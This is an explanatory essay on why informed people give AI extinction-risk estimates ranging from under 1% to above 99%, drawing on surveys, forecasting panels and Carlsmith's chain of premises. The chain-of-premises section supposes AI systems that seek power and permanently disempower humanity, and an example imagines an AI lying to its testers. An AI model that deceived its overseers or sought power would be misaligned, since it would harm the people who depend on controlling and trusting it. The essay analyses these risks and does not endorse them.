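# Why informed experts disagree about AI extinction risk, and how to judge who engages with counterarguments

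## What the experts are asked and how far apart their answers are

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause the death of every human being. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes two broad worries among experts, that people will turn very powerful systems into weapons or that people will lose control of them. Neither has happened, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. People who study the risk instead give personal estimates, which range from far below 1% to above 99%.

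Researchers have collected such estimates in surveys since 2016. The subject reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both of gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people actually want), publicly backed him and gave a numerical estimate of the danger. People on the concerned side of the dispute give an AI catastrophe a high probability, and sceptics give it a low one. The border between them is loose, so someone at 5% could count as either, depending on who they are being compared with.

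### What the numbers are probabilities of

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Someone with a credence of 10% in a claim should regard nine-to-one odds against it as a fair bet. "P(doom)" is the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and people often state it without giving a date or defining the catastrophe. Some people use the term to mean literal extinction, as Axios notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

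Extinction means that all humans die. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that covers extinction and any other permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), calls an event catastrophic if civilisation can eventually rebuild and existential if it never can.

Permanent disempowerment is the main way to have an existential catastrophe without extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a world in which humans remain numerous and even prosperous but no longer have meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. To meet the definition, people must also have no realistic way to regain that influence. Handing a great deal of work to machines does not qualify as long as people can still revise the arrangement.

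A global catastrophe, in the forecasting studies, is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. (Grey and Segerie also use a figure of about 10% of humanity for their catastrophic category, but they count people affected, which is a much lower bar than people killed.)

A person can consistently give different probabilities for extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe. Suppose that, for the years up to 2100, someone gives 1% to AI killing everyone within a few years, 6% to humans surviving in comfort but losing control for good, and 4% to an AI-caused war or pandemic that kills a fifth of humanity, after which the survivors rebuild. The remaining 89% goes to futures with none of these. Their probability of extinction is then 1%, of existential catastrophe 7% (1% + 6%), and of global catastrophe 5% (1% + 4%). A reporter who asked for their p(doom) could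 defensibly print any of these numbers, or 11% for all three outcomes combined. Global catastrophe gets a lower number than existential catastrophe here because the comfortable loss of control kills nobody, even though "global catastrophe" sounds milder and therefore likelier.

### What large groups of experts answered

The most quoted survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the fourth round, which the project ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is close to existential catastrophe as defined above, and much broader than extinction. The question has no end date.

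The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who published in 2023 at six leading AI conferences and journals, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an account in the Hungarian business press. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the organisers removed those invited by mistake. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. A minority of very high answers raised the mean to 18.3%, so a newspaper can report "10%" or "18%" from the same data.

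The answers varied more widely than either figure shows. Hanania, a political commentator, reports that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, the median answer was 10%, and a quarter answered 25% or more, with the highest answers reaching 100%. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything", which fairly describes the chart. Portfolio reports that, across three wordings of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

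These figures have several limitations. Nine in ten of the people invited did not answer. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the sample came from. The answers were also more than eighteen months old when they were published, which is a long time in this field.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a different exercise called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It returns to the same panel of experts every month or so, along with a group of superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel gave its probabilities for a global catastrophe directly caused by AI, in the strict sense of more than 10% of humanity dead within five years. The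 Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports these medians for the experts:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the "slow" scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. The "rapid" scenario has AI matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% in the rapid scenario, so AI would account for most of the century's danger.

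The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for this question, but it gives both groups' answers for a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability of that at 70% and the median expert at 62%. Superforecasters are known for being less worried about AI than experts because of their answers on extinction, but they gave the higher estimate for this smaller event.

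Smaller polls give results roughly in line with the AI Impacts survey. The technology site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten saw at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century. Nearly half the respondents also expected AI to be good for humanity on the whole. These answers are compatible, since a person can expect a good outcome and still think a catastrophe is far too likely.

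### What individuals have said

The most widely circulated numbers come from individuals' interviews and posts. Axios collected several in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported Hubinger's. The Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from SMARTmania, covered video interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with current and former staff of the AI companies.

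| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Horizon | Source and date of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "p(doom)" | None reported | Axios, no date given |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About half | Extinction | None reported | SMARTmania, 2026 |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Around 20% | "p(doom)" | None reported | Axios, no date given |
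| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None reported | Axios, no date given |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | "p(doom)" | None reported | Axios, "more recently" |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | Ten years | Los Angeles Times, September 2026 |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | None reported | SMARTmania, 2026 |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Less likely than nuclear holocaust | "p(doom)" | None reported | Axios, no date given |

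Only Hubinger's entry has a number, a named outcome and a horizon. His "over 10%" looks like the bottom of Amodei's range, but this doesn't show that the two men agree, because Hubinger's figure is for literal extinction within ten years and Amodei's has no date. If a 10% risk per decade stayed constant until 2100, it would compound to 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%. Hubinger may well believe that the danger peaks soon and then falls, which would make his figure for the century much lower.

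News coverage can quickly lose details such as the time horizon and the outcome. In the body of the Los Angeles Times article, Hubinger speaks of the next decade, but the bullet-point summary above it has "this decade", which most naturally means by about 2030 rather than 2036. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, refers to extinction, but the article quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

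Hinton, whose own range is among the most cited, has little confidence in such estimates. He told CNN that people who produce them are "just giving you their gut feeling." LeCun, at the other end of the table, also calls any figure a wild guess. Both agree that nobody has measured the danger, though they disagree about its size. The numbers still carry some information, because people with a gut feeling of 20% act differently from people with a gut feeling of one in a million. That difference needs explaining even if neither number is precise.

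### How much of the gap is real

These figures would be somewhat closer if everyone had answered the same question. We can roughly estimate how much closer from the LEAP medians, because the same panel answered each version of the question.

The median expert's answer depends on both the end date and the assumed pace of AI progress. With slow progress, moving the end date from 2030 to 2100 raises the answer from 0.08% to 2%, a factor of 25. With rapid progress, the same move raises it by a factor of 10. For 2100, the answer is five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Changing both the date and the pace raises it from 0.08% to 10%, a factor of 125. Two journalists could therefore accurately quote the same experts on the same kind of catastrophe and print numbers that differ by a factor of more than 100.

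The threshold for what counts as a disaster has an effect of similar size. The median expert gives a 62% chance by 2050 to an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and between 1% and 5% to one that kills a tenth of humanity. Thresholds also differ between studies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study by MIT researchers, in which experts rated risks anonymously, saw how their peers reasoned and then revised their ratings. The 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, while LEAP's figures for the same year were 0.08% to 1%. The two panels may not disagree at all, because they were judging different events. LEAP's figures are for the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. The MIT definition, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts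 Warn*, included anything above a million deaths, above $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

Smaller changes in wording matter less, at least among specialists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the previous AI Impacts round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. That effect is noticeable but modest compared with a factor of 125.

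But wording can change answers to related questions far more than this. In the 2024 round, the researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, and of every occupation being fully automated by 2098. Portfolio notes that the organisers cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. The Forecasting Research Institute found in 2022 that the general public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and below one in ten million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very rare events. Wording presumably affects experts less when they take their time, and LEAP panellists spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

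The assumed scenario is the hardest of these differences to see, because most people never state it. Using LEAP's medians, someone who gives the rapid scenario a probability of *q* and the slow scenario the rest should put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at roughly 2% + 8% × *q*. (This is approximate, because medians don't average exactly and progress could fall between the two scenarios.) The result is 2.8% for someone who puts *q* at 10% and 9.2% for someone who puts it at 90%. The second estimate is about three times the first, even though both people agree on how dangerous each kind of AI would be.

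*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives some evidence about the panel's own *q*. The median expert put an 80% chance on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, defined as a system that outperforms a top-tenth professional at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens at all, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The rapid scenario requires more than this by 2030. Most of the panel therefore seems not to expect the scenario that the 10% figure assumes, so quoting that figure as "what experts think" is misleading.

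A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% may also be assuming that governments will step in in time to prevent extinction. A reader of Hanania's article makes this point in the comments, and adds that the sceptic then cannot cite the low estimate as a reason for governments not to step in. Someone who says 1% and someone who says 20% might disagree mainly about what governments will do.

Experts' answers still differ widely when everyone is asked the same question. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk, by 2050, of extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg answered between 60% and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very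 weak.

The institute's 2022 forecasting tournament also gave everyone the same definition and date. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, a factor of about eight. The middle half of the AI Impacts sample spans a factor of 25, though some of that spread must come from respondents imagining different dates. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 study of people chosen because they disagreed. Their figures for an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%, a factor of about 170. A hundredfold gap can therefore come from mismatched questions alone, or from real disagreement among people who have agreed on the exact wording of the question.

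### Who counts as an informed expert

Building AI systems prepares someone to answer only parts of the question of extinction risk, though the AI Impacts survey treats AI researchers as the experts. How fast capabilities will grow is a question for computer scientists. Whether companies and governments would restrain a dangerous system is one for economists and political scientists. Whether anything could kill every human, including those on remote islands, depends on biology, weapons and logistics, and most machine-learning researchers know no more about these than other educated people. Turning all this into a probability is a separate skill. An informed expert, then, is someone who knows at least one of these areas well and is familiar with the main arguments from the others.

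The LEAP panel reflects this view. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts who answered that round: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. The superforecasters qualify through their forecasting record, which they built mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a record on extinction. The MIT study had its participants rate only the risks in which they had expertise. That is sensible for individual risks but leaves open who should judge how the risks combine.

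Staff of the leading AI companies see the newest systems first, so their opinions deserve some weight, but they are hard to sample fairly. Palisade Research found its interviewees through its own contacts, and acknowledges that safety team members are overrepresented and that most people who agreed to talk had something to say. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

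*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The result matches the human median of 10%, but the paper warns that the answers probably echo published expert polls in the training data. The models are therefore not another panel, and the match does not confirm the human estimate.

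Professional habits also affect whether experts give a number at all. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, describes an October 2026 event where safety researchers speculated freely about the far future and the academics were reluctant to join in. The author attributes this reluctance to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a reputation for overpromising, after which academics came to value rigorous results over prediction. Surveys that ask for probabilities can't record that reluctance well. In the Nordic poll, some respondents called the risk high, some called it low, and others said far too little is known to make an estimate. Any average of the percentages leaves out this last group.

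## How careful reasoners arrive at very different probabilities

### Where people start

Someone who has to put a probability on an unfamiliar event usually begins with how often similar things have happened. The set of similar past cases is called the reference class, and the probability it suggests, before any evidence about the case at hand, is called the prior. Choosing the class takes judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) illustrate this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* with an example from Philip Tetlock, who did the original research on superforecasters. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. All of these had happened before, at different rates.

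Sceptics about AI extinction tend to start from how rarely the world changes abruptly. New technologies usually take decades to spread, and humanity has so far outlived every prediction of its end. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction (including a fall in population below 5,000) by 2100 from causes other than human activity at 0.0043%, or about one in 23,000, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. Anyone reasoning from that kind of record would start with a probability about that low.

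People who worry about AI extinction risk more often start from what happened to less capable species when a more capable one arrived. Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread through Europe, and gorillas now depend on people's willingness to leave them some forest. Given these cases, 50% can seem like a reasonable initial estimate of the risk.

Neither reference class fits AI well. No earlier upheaval involved people building something more capable than themselves, and a long record of survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Neanderthals didn't design modern humans or test them first, and some less capable species, such as rats and crows, have benefited from living alongside us. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far doesn't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal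 points out that such a count would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only from today's technology, which isn't what people are worried about.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a prior should change when evidence comes in. It is simplest with odds, where a probability of 20% becomes 1 to 4:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if catastrophe is coming ÷ probability of the evidence if it isn't)

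Suppose Ana starts with a 1% probability of AI catastrophe (odds of 1 to 99) and Tom with 50% (1 to 1). Researchers then catch a new AI system lying to its testers, and both Ana and Tom think this is five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. This factor of five is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying by it raises Ana's odds to 5 to 99 (4.8%) and Tom's to 5 to 1 (83%). Neither has made a mistake, but Tom's odds are still 99 times Ana's because the evidence multiplied both by the same amount.

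Very strong evidence would bring Ana and Tom together in practice. With a likelihood ratio of 10,000, Ana would reach 99% and Tom 99.99%. But evidence that strong may not arrive before the outcome does. They may also disagree about the ratio if Ana thinks any half-finished system will sometimes lie. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that little evidence can currently change anyone's estimate, so forecasts mostly reflect people's priors.

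### Multiplying along a chain

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power for themselves would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, a drastic loss of humanity's prospects) by 2070. He had in mind systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people.

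Carlsmith split the claim into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these estimates gave a probability of about 5% that all six hold.

A dozen reviewers, including the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel and the forecaster Eli Lifland, then went through the same chain of premises at Open Philanthropy's request. The forecasting company Good Judgment also put the premises to superforecasters, who answered alone, challenged one another on a shared platform, and gave final answers in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median answers.

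| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters | Garfinkel | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | 15% | 75% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
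| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 75% | 95% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 30% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 0.4% | 30% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three of the six premises. Their medians for those premises multiply to 42%, against his 21%, but their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. So they accepted that powerful AI is coming and will be hard to make safe, and disagreed with him mainly about whether people would contain the problem once it started. Part of the gap isn't about forecasting, since Carlsmith regards the last premise as largely a question of ethics. That premise accounts for a factor of 2.4 in the 25-fold difference between their overall probabilities.

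The 2022 tournament gives another reason to doubt that timing explains the whole disagreement. Hadshar reports that after it ended, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI arrives by 2070, where AGI means AI that can cheaply replace human labour or change the world as much as that would. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and still six times as high with it.

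Garfinkel and Lifland never differ by more than a factor of five on any one premise, and they nearly agree on the second. Their totals are still 74 times apart, because multiplying the probabilities compounds the differences. For example, 80% and 35% are both ordinary answers to a hard question about the future, but six steps at 80% each give 0.8⁶, or 26%, while six steps at 35% each give 0.35⁶, or 0.18%, which is more than a hundred times smaller.

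The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Carlsmith's own estimate also varied. When he used low-end and high-end values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to above 10%.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates calculates the risk while allowing for the probability at each step to be wrong by orders of magnitude. A few high-risk possibilities then raise the average, while most possibilities fall below it. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is 1.6%, and Bates thinks the real risk is more likely than not below 3%.

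### Does splitting a claim into steps shrink it?

The reviewer whose estimate was above 77% was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares calls the report clear, extensive and well-reasoned in his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. But he and the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, think this way of estimating makes the answer too low.

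The *Multiple stage fallacy* article on the reference site Arbital gives Yudkowsky's favourite example of the fallacy. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and concluded that he had at most a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets had Trump at 75%. The 2% estimate may have been reasonable in August, but Silver's probabilities for the later stages were too low, because a Trump who had already passed four stages was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had pictured.

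Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps as if they were independent can greatly understate the risk. Suppose AI safety is either hard or easy, with a 50% chance of each. If it's hard, each of six steps toward catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and if it's easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers any one step in isolation will correctly give it 50%, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. The true probability is half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.1⁶, or about 27%. It is higher because once the first few steps have happened, safety is almost certainly hard, so each remaining step should get nearly 90%.

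People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability as high as 95%, so anyone who adds enough stages can push the estimated probability of almost any claim toward zero. A listed stage may also turn out to be unnecessary. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, which never happened because Trump had already collected enough delegates.

Jeff Kaufman had used the same method to estimate whether cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work, and Yudkowsky had called his estimate a ridiculous example of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answers that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier ones and had no wish to get a low number, since he would have signed up if the result had been high enough. He admits that it's hard to properly imagine a world where the first five steps have happened. But businesses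 routinely estimate how many potential customers will buy something by multiplying the rates at each stage, and Kaufman says this works far better than guessing the final figure. Carlsmith adds, in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that leaving a claim whole is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to be true at once.

The AI estimates show some sign of the bias. Another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave the six premises probabilities that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' median probabilities multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. The bias may not be the cause, since Kokotajlo may have counted catastrophes that bypass the six premises, and a group's median probabilities for the premises need not multiply to its median overall estimate. Carlsmith rewrote his argument with only three premises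 and got 5% again, but this was a weak test because he was so used to the longer version. Even if the bias explains the superforecasters' fivefold gap, correcting it raises their estimate only to 1%, which is still far below Soares's.

On the other hand, disaster might have several routes, and each one adds to the total risk. Carlsmith's product covers just one. It leaves out, for instance, people who use AI to seize power and systems that someone builds out of curiosity without any strong incentive. Five independent routes with a 4% chance each give 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. Soares thinks survival, rather than disaster, is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If it needs six successes at 80% each, humanity has about a 26% chance of surviving.

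*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that a long list of routes to disaster can inflate an estimate, just as a long list of stages can shrink it. Someone who feels silly writing 0.1% and instead gives each of ten independent routes a 10% chance has implied about a 65% chance of disaster. Whether a single failure would be fatal or people could correct it matters much more than whether the estimate is laid out as stages or routes, and the layout can't settle that question.

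### How far to trust a long argument

Someone can follow an argument like Carlsmith's, find nothing wrong with it, and still not really believe the conclusion. Carlsmith shares some of this doubt. His scenario strikes him as one very specific way the future could go, and he thinks such detailed pictures generally turn out wrong, often for reasons nobody had discussed. He also knows that most of the people he talks to about AI risk are friends and colleagues who were already worried about it.

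We can write this doubt as a weighted average. Let *w* be the weight a person puts on the argument, and the rest go to whatever they would have believed without it:

overall probability = *w* × (probability from the argument) + (1 − *w*) × (starting probability)

Suppose the argument implies a 30% probability of extinction, and two people both start at 0.1%. If one gives the argument a weight of 90% and the other gives it 5%, they end up at 27% and 1.6%. They could agree on every premise and still differ by a factor of seventeen.

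There is no agreed way to set *w*. A sceptic can say that one hidden mistake makes a chain of plausible steps worthless. Others can reply that there is little except argument to go on when an event has no precedent, and that picking a reference class is itself a theoretical choice. Carlsmith thinks much of his disagreement with the superforecasters is over how heavily to weigh considerations that everybody already knows about. Such judgements are hard to argue about, and good forecasters may have their biggest advantage in making them. He became somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning because of the superforecasters' numbers and because markets and academic economists don't seem to expect explosive growth from AI, though he did not move far.

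The formula makes extreme answers harder to justify. If the argument implies a 30% chance of extinction, a total below one in a million requires giving the argument a weight of less than one in 300,000. Someone who thinks they have found a fatal flaw in the argument can ignore the 30%, but they should still allow for being wrong about the flaw. Someone at 99.99% has the same problem, because they have left only one chance in 10,000 to cover every possible mistake in their reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is himself concerned about AI risk. He holds that people should count the unreliability of a risk assessment as part of the risk, and that this unreliability is often the largest part when probabilities are low.

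### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on any existing estimate of AI extinction risk. A forecaster can justify a number with past cases, a theory or a good track record, and they argue that all three fail here. Researchers can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids because they can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and can use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would darken the skies. They have no comparable basis for estimating the risk of losing control of an AI.

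Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can tell from a forecaster's record whether the forecaster greatly exaggerates rare dangers. They compare one forecaster who always gives the true probability with another who does the same but never goes below 1%, even for much rarer events. They calculate that telling the two apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, and a trillion with the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

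I'm afraid this part proves too much.

Researchers could test how well people forecast rare events by scoring their low-probability forecasts separately. In this thought experiment, events to which the second forecaster assigns a 1% probability happen about 0.5% of the time. Across 2,000 such questions, the forecaster would expect 20 events but only about 10 should happen, which is enough to show that the forecaster overestimates these probabilities. The stronger objection is that skill at forecasting rare floods or coups may not carry over to AI, just as a perfect record on elections wouldn't make anyone an authority on alien landings.

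Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research and worried people are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the numbers. That is a reasonable view about the burden of proof, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk.

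In probably the best short reply to the essay, Aryeh Englander commented that uncertainty weakens confident claims on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. If the risk is so hard to estimate, it's difficult to see how they can be confident of that. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asks that those policies also work if it is high.

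Molly Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* because numbers let people check later who was right about AI progress and can be used alongside scenario planning. Such checking works best for questions that resolve soon, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI milestones, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends that policymakers also use ways of expressing uncertainty that don't require a probability.

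Some decisions don't need a precise probability. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) model a planner who acts for the good of humanity, and find that even a low chance of catastrophe justifies large spending on AI safety. If the risk can't fall to zero, the planner may prefer not to build the technology at all. This may not hold if extra wealth can improve people's lives without limit, but the planner would still spend heavily to reduce the risk.

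Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of reasoning, which reminds them of Pascal's wager, where an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. But the case for modest spending doesn't depend on infinite stakes, or even on counting future generations. Suppose a safety programme would remove one hundredth of the risk of extinction. With eight billion people alive, that saves 80,000 lives in expectation if the risk is 0.1%, and eight million if it is 10%. If the programme costs a few hundred million dollars, it is very good value in both cases. The weak point is the assumption that it would remove one hundredth of the risk, because a p(doom) gives no information about how much any particular measure would help.

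A long worldwide halt to AI development is much harder to judge, because it would be enormously expensive and could easily be worth the cost if the chance of extinction is 10% but not if it is 0.1%. So the estimates help least with decisions like this one, where governments would most like to have them.

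## Which premises the two sides dispute

People who disagree about extinction risk may disagree about what AI is like now, what will happen, what causes what, what a word means, or what is worth protecting. The distinction matters because research can settle a dispute about causes but not one about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out which of these disagreements divide people, using 491 of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast consists of interviews with scientists and technology executives, typically two or three hours long.

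### What the podcast guests disagreed about

The study sorts every premise into one of five kinds.

- A factual premise is about the present or the past. LeCun, for example, says that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history.
- A forecast is about the future, such as LeCun's expectation that superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at everything) will emerge gradually.
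- A causal premise is about what leads to what. LeCun thinks personal AI assistants will block manipulative messages from other AIs, much as a spam filter would.
- A definitional premise is about what a term covers. The investor Marc Andreessen counts any claim without testable hypotheses as religious speculation.
- An evaluative premise is about what is good or bad, for instance that human extinction would be unacceptable.

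Two language models independently summarised each guest's views and broke them down into conclusions and premises, including unstated premises. A third model compared their work and wrote the final version. This gave 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different guest, and checked whether one person could consistently hold both. They classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs (82%) as inconsistent.

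For nearly all of those pairs, the models identified specific premises that clashed. Some of these disagreements would disappear if the speakers settled another one, so the researchers separated them from the "root" disagreements, which don't depend on any other. They also calculated how often each kind of premise appeared in the arguments. If people were equally likely to disagree about any premise, the two columns below would match.

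| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Causal claims and forecasts make up 39% of the premises but 66% of the root disagreements. Claims about current facts make up a smaller share of the root disagreements than of the premises, so the two sides mostly agree about today's AI and disagree about where it leads. Values are also underrepresented among the root disagreements, but this finding is weaker because values made up 16.1% of all clashes, almost exactly their share of the premises.

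### LeCun and Yampolskiy side by side

LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both appeared on the podcast in 2024, in separate episodes. LeCun concluded that people can manage the catastrophic risks of AI by developing it gradually and adding countermeasures as they go. Yampolskiy concluded that controlling superintelligence for good is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven clashes between their arguments and traced them to three roots:

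- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (a forecast)
- whether well-behaved AIs could defeat rogue ones and so make failures recoverable (a causal claim)
- whether the history of countermeasures applies to a danger that allows no second chance (which the models labelled factual)

The other four disputes all depend on the first underlying disagreement. For example, LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe through decades of refinement, and that comparison only holds if there is time to refine AI in the same way.

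This breakdown is helpful, but it lists three roots where I see two disagreements, one about speed and one about recovery. The second and third roots both set LeCun against Yampolskiy's premise that nobody recovers from extinction. The "factual" label is also odd, because whether an old pattern will continue is a question about the future. Their conclusions don't strictly contradict each other either, just as an engineer can call the risk of a bridge collapsing manageable and still refuse to guarantee that it will stand forever.

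Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed what guests said, and that guests may have been convinced by other reasons. The sample is a single podcast whose guests were not a random sample of experts, and some interviews are eight years old. The models had to fill in at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they worked from summaries written by models and checked only the extraction, not the later matching of disagreements. At that later step, the first two models both found 74% of the clashes about existential risk in the final list. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general pattern, which matches what the 2023 adversarial collaboration found by questioning people directly.

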